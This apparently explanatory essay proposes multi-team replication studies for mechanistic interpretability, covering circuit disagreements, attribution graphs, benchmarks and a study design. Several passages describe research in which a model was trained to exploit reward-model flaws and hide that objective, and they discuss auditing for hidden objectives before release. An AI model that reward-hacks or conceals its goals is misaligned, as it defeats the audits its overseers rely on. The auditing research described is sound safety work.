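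If an organiser had given the task to twenty teams, some would probably have reported matrices and others families of shuffles. The disagreement would have been obvious at once, but a majority vote would have chosen an incomplete answer, and someone would still have had to work out how the two answers were related. Stander and colleagues write that understanding why the interpretations diverged took extensive effort, even in a setting this simple.

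### Studies with several teams so far

Interpretability has had one exercise in which several teams independently searched the same model for an answer that the organisers knew. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The model learned to do whatever it believed these systems would rate highly, and to hide that aim. Four teams that did not know the objective then had three days to look for anything concerning.

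Three of the teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They used sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its answers, and it did not find the objective.

This study resembles NARPS in its blinding and free choice of method, and it improves on NARPS because the organisers knew the right answer. But four teams are too few to estimate how often teams succeed, and the team that failed had different access from the others, so its result is weak evidence about variation between analysts. Teams could also find the objective by reading training data, so their success does not show that interpretability findings are reliable.

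Replication across organisations has gone further with attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features influence one another as a model processes a single prompt. Anthropic researchers introduced them in a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 2025 Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind reported on several independent implementations of the method, mostly on small open models.

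Many of the original findings reappeared. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Gemma-2-2B first activated features for Texas and then features that promote the answer "Austin". It also used shortcuts directly from Dallas to Austin.

Other results depended on the method. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied the graphs to the Greater-Than task in GPT-2, which earlier researchers had explained with a circuit. The graphs gave a somewhat different picture, with many features that respond only to a narrow range of years. One feature promoted even numbers when the input year was odd, which does not help with the task. For addition, other researchers had found that models represent numbers on a helix and add them using trigonometry. The graphs instead showed something like a lookup table, with features for particular combinations of numbers.

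Lindsey and colleagues trace this partly to the small networks behind the graphs, whose training preserves information but not its geometry. They also note that each graph covers one prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds numbers in general. This looks much like the permutation dispute, where two sound methods each recovered part of the mechanism. The exercise cannot show how often independent analysts disagree, because the groups studied different models and inventors of the method were among the authors.

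Competitions bring more teams together on the same problem. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes one on locating circuits and causal variables, the internal values that represent a concept in a task. One entry combined several circuit-finding methods, and another improved the selection of connections. Such a competition shows which method scores best on an agreed metric, but fixing the metric removes much of the analytic freedom that a many-analysts study sets out to measure.

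Second Look Research produces open replications of published interpretability and AI safety studies, one paper at a time. Fellows in its 2026 summer program found that published code was sometimes incomplete or used different settings from the paper, and that writing up a replication could take longer than the engineering. One careful replication can reveal an error or an undisclosed setting, but it adds only one more answer to the question and cannot show how widely answers would vary between teams.

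No interpretability study appears to have followed NARPS's example by asking many independent teams to test the same written hypotheses about one network and then comparing their answers.

### What many teams would reveal

The best argument for a multi-team replication is that analysts make choices no organiser would think to list. In Mahale's grid, for example, every explanation was a set of connections, so no combination of choices could have produced a lookup table, a helix or a family of shuffles.

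Hu and colleagues similarly ask researchers to treat the object of explanation as a hypothesis. A mechanism may lie at the level of single neurons, features, circuits, or patterns across many units, and researchers tend to assume it lies wherever their method gave a promising result. One group can vary its settings thousands of times and still study only the level it started with, while independent teams may start at different levels.

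The number of teams determines how many unusual choices a study is likely to catch. If a fraction p of researchers would make a certain choice, the chance that at least one of n teams makes it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 10% of researchers would make a particular analytic choice, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 teams will make it. If 5% would make it, the chance is 64%. With ten teams, the chances are 65% and 40%. These figures assume that the organisers recruit from the whole field. Twenty teams that learned from the same tutorials and use the same software would reveal far fewer of the choices researchers make.

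Multi-team replications also show how researchers work in practice. A grid usually counts every combination of choices once, however many researchers would use it. Mahale's 73.2% flip rate therefore applies to that grid, and nobody knows the rate for two working researchers. It could be much lower if most of them make similar choices and discard circuits that perform badly. It could also be higher, because the grid left out real analysts' mistakes and differences in wording.

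A multi-team study could also measure whether researchers anticipate the disagreement between teams. The NARPS teams did not, and the study's prediction markets were far too optimistic. Interpretability researchers may judge their field better, but there seems to be no comparable evidence.

### Reasons to spend the effort elsewhere

The obvious objection is the labour involved. The finance study alone took about 27 person-years, and the people qualified to take part could otherwise be developing better methods. Lan and colleagues point out that checking others' work brings researchers little prestige, so organisers would also need to give them a reason to join. NARPS did this partly by offering co-authorship.

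Interpretability is also less settled than brain imaging was in 2020. Most NARPS teams used one of a few established software packages and followed the same broad steps, whereas interpretability researchers still disagree about what an explanation should consist of. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), the field's list of unsolved problems, has more than two dozen authors from over a dozen organisations, including members of both groups that first disagreed about permutations. A study that takes a year to organise could measure disagreement about methods that researchers have since abandoned.

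This objection applies to the detailed results more than to the whole exercise. Findings about a particular ablation method would soon be out of date. A finding that most teams can recover a planted mechanism, or that teams with opposite answers are equally confident, would remain useful as a baseline. Lan and colleagues agree that free exploration suits a young field, but they think interpretability now has enough experience to start setting standards.

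A stronger objection is that networks are easier to experiment on than brains. The NARPS teams had a fixed set of noisy scans, whereas an interpretability researcher can add prompts until sampling noise is negligible, undo any intervention and try another. For questions such as whether the replacement value changes a circuit, computing results across a grid of analytic choices is therefore better than recruiting many teams.

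Benchmarks with known answers can show which teams are right, which NARPS could not do. Miller and colleagues used tiny models compiled from a written program for this purpose. SynthSAEBench, listed on the interpretability tools website Neuronpedia, tests sparse autoencoders on about 16,000 artificial features whose true values the researchers know. If teams disagree about a natural mechanism, the organisers may learn only that at least some teams are wrong or that their explanations are incomplete.

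However, benchmarks and grids both depend on their designers' choices. A method can do well on artificial features and still fail on a language model whose features have a different structure. Even full knowledge of a task does not reveal the mechanism, as every researcher knew exactly what the permutation networks computed but not how they computed it.

### Cheaper alternatives

Several proposals would reveal part of what a multi-team study would reveal, at lower cost.

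| Approach | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Stability report | Results that change with the prompts or random seed | Stable findings with the wrong interpretation |
| Computed grid | The effect of each listed choice | Choices and kinds of explanation that nobody listed |
| Pre-registration | Whether researchers changed the analysis after seeing results | Other defensible plans |
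| Benchmark with known answers | Methods that give wrong answers | Failures that occur only in natural networks |
| AI agents as analysts | Some unlisted choices, at low cost | Habits that the agents share |
| Continuous reviewing | Criticisms and failed replications that never became papers | Problems that no reader looks for |

Stability reports are the easiest to adopt, because the bootstrap reruns that *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* recommends need computing time but almost no extra labour. These reruns would catch many fragile circuits, though they would not have caught the permutation dispute, in which both groups' observations reappeared across many networks.

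Pre-registration works better for confirming an idea than for discovering one. Stander and colleagues noticed their families of shuffles by looking at histograms, and a plan that committed them to searching for matrices might have kept them from noticing. Once they had the idea, though, they could have registered the prediction that the absolute value would lower the loss. That prediction was risky, and it distinguished their account from the rival one.

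AI agents are becoming capable of doing replication work. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a system whose agents propose a mechanism, test it with a library of 32 methods, and check whether supported conclusions survive a change of method, dataset or model. To measure how reliably the system runs experiments, they had it reproduce 16 published papers. Human experts and a language model scored its reproductions higher than those of a general programming agent and an earlier AI-scientist system.

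In one of its own investigations, the system identified an attention head in a small Pythia model that helps the model answer questions about what another person believes. Setting the head's activations to zero reduced accuracy on these questions from 86% to 34%. The choice to set activations to zero changed results in earlier circuit studies, so a second analyst should test this finding with another replacement value.

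AI agents could run hundreds of analyses of one network, and experiments by Bertran and colleagues on ordinary datasets suggest that the agents would disagree in informative ways. But agents that share a model or a library of methods may all overlook the same explanation. They may also recall a published result instead of finding it themselves. The IOI circuit is so well known that an agent could report it without examining GPT-2.

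Lan and colleagues propose continuous reviewing, in which researchers keep checking and discussing a study after publication. This would happen on a shared platform that collects replications, negative results, partial results and criticisms. Much of this material already exists, but it is scattered across forum posts, social media threads and private messages.

The platform would turn recurring lessons into guidelines, which anyone could challenge with evidence. For example, if a page proposed a test for circuits, a researcher who had found a flaw in the test could add the result there. Software would also trace which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on. If one of them turned out to be false, the system would lower the confidence assigned to the claim and alert the people following it. Lan and colleagues point to precedents such as MIAME, a minimum reporting standard for a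 type of genetics experiment, and GRADE, which rates the certainty of medical evidence.

Lan and colleagues also anticipate the objection that standards would discourage new methods, and answer that guidelines should set minimal requirements, remain open to revision and never serve as a definitive test of quality. Participation is a harder problem, because the platform needs many active users and the team acknowledges that it does not have them yet. They hope public profiles of reviews and partial contributions will give researchers credit for this work.

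Continuous reviewing would probably have shortened the permutation dispute, because the failed attempts to find matrix multiplication could have appeared beside the original paper months earlier. But reviewers choose which papers to check and see the published answer before they start, so their comments cannot show how often independent researchers would have reached the same answer.

### A workable design

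A multi-team study of interpretability could be much smaller than NARPS and still answer questions that the alternatives cannot. Twenty teams of two people working for three weeks would take 120 person-weeks, or about two and a half person-years, plus the organisers' time. That would be enough teams to distinguish broad agreement from an even split, but too few to rank the causes of disagreement. If 70% of the teams answered yes, for example, the standard error of that figure would be about 10 percentage points. A computed grid could be used to rank the causes instead.

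**The model.** All teams would receive the same open language model, large enough to have varied behaviour and small enough to run on one machine. Before releasing it, the organisers would train a few new behaviours into it, changing only certain components so that they know where the changes are. This is more informative than planting an objective, as in the auditing game, because that does not reveal how the model's weights carry out the objective.

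The organisers would write perhaps eight hypotheses. Some would describe planted mechanisms correctly and others incorrectly, so that the organisers could count both misses and false alarms. The rest would concern natural behaviours with no known answer. One of these might be that ablating the ten most important attention heads removes at least half of the model's preference for the correct name.

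That sentence leaves the replacement value and the prompts open. To find out whether teams disagree because they read the question differently, the organisers could give a randomly chosen half of the teams a version that specifies both. If the disagreement disappears in that half, most of it came from the wording, and if it remains, it came from the analysis. NARPS gave all teams the same wording, so it could not make this comparison.

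Teams would work privately and promise not to discuss their results, as the NARPS teams did. Each team would submit a yes or no for every hypothesis, a confidence rating, its code and a record of the analyses it tried and dropped.

Each team would also submit a score for every component it examined, including those below its cut-off. These scores correspond to the unthresholded brain maps in NARPS, which revealed both the similarities and the sign errors. Without the scores, the organisers could not tell whether two teams with different circuits had found different mechanisms or had used different cut-offs.

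Teams may describe a mechanism at different levels, and a list of features cannot be compared directly with a list of attention heads. The organisers could therefore ask every team to predict the results of 50 interventions that nobody has run, such as how the output changes when one head's activation is replaced with its activation from another prompt. Any explanation of the behaviour should support such predictions. The organisers would then run the interventions and score the teams, which they could do even for natural behaviours whose mechanisms nobody knows.

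Before opening the submissions, the organisers would run a registered grid of analyses on the same hypotheses. They would also give the task to AI agents built on models from several companies. The most valuable result might be the share of human teams whose choices or conclusions appear in neither the grid nor the agents' analyses. If that share is close to zero, later studies could use grids and agents without human teams. If it is large, published grids understate how much results depend on the analyst.

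In the follow-up, teams with conflicting answers would look at each other's work and try to design an experiment for which their explanations predict different results. The organisers would keep the original answers as the main result, because discussion can also lead teams to copy each other, as the AI agents did in the finance experiment. This stage may produce the best explanation, since in the permutation dispute a new analysis was needed to show that both sides were partly right.

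### Claims that would justify the cost

Most interpretability findings do not need multi-team replication. A claim about how GPT-2 small completes a sentence can wait for an ordinary replication, since nobody will be harmed if an error goes uncorrected for a few years. Using many teams makes sense when someone will act on the claim, a mistake would be serious, and tests of the model's behaviour cannot settle the question.

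The last condition rules out more than one might expect. A company that uses a probe to detect false statements can measure how often the probe is right on new examples without knowing what it has learned. The company can also test a steering method this way if the tests resemble real use, though Lan and colleagues warn that a benchmark may not. Knowing the mechanism matters most when the behaviour is rare, when the model might conceal it, or when the claim extends to conditions that nobody can test in advance.

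A claim that a model has no hidden objective meets all of these conditions. Additional teams are especially useful here because it is a claim of absence. If a capable team would miss a hidden objective a quarter of the time, three such teams whose mistakes are independent would all miss it less than 2% of the time (0.25³). If the teams use the same tools and tend to miss the same things, that figure could stay close to 25%. An organiser checking such a claim before a model's release should therefore care more about recruiting teams with different methods than about the number of teams.

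Lindsey and colleagues propose a benchmark of auditing games to find out how often teams miss things. The games would have secrets ranging from a single hidden word to a complex goal, and the researchers want to measure how long people take to go from noticing a behaviour to explaining it correctly. The results would give a safety team some basis for judging how much reassurance an unsuccessful search provides.

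Explanations that companies give regulators are another candidate. Under Mahale's proposed filing rule, the provider would list the defensible analyses. Two or three outside teams, working only from the model and the written claim, could check whether that list omits any they would have run. This would cost far less than a full study, and a regulator could reserve it for systems whose approval depends on the explanation.
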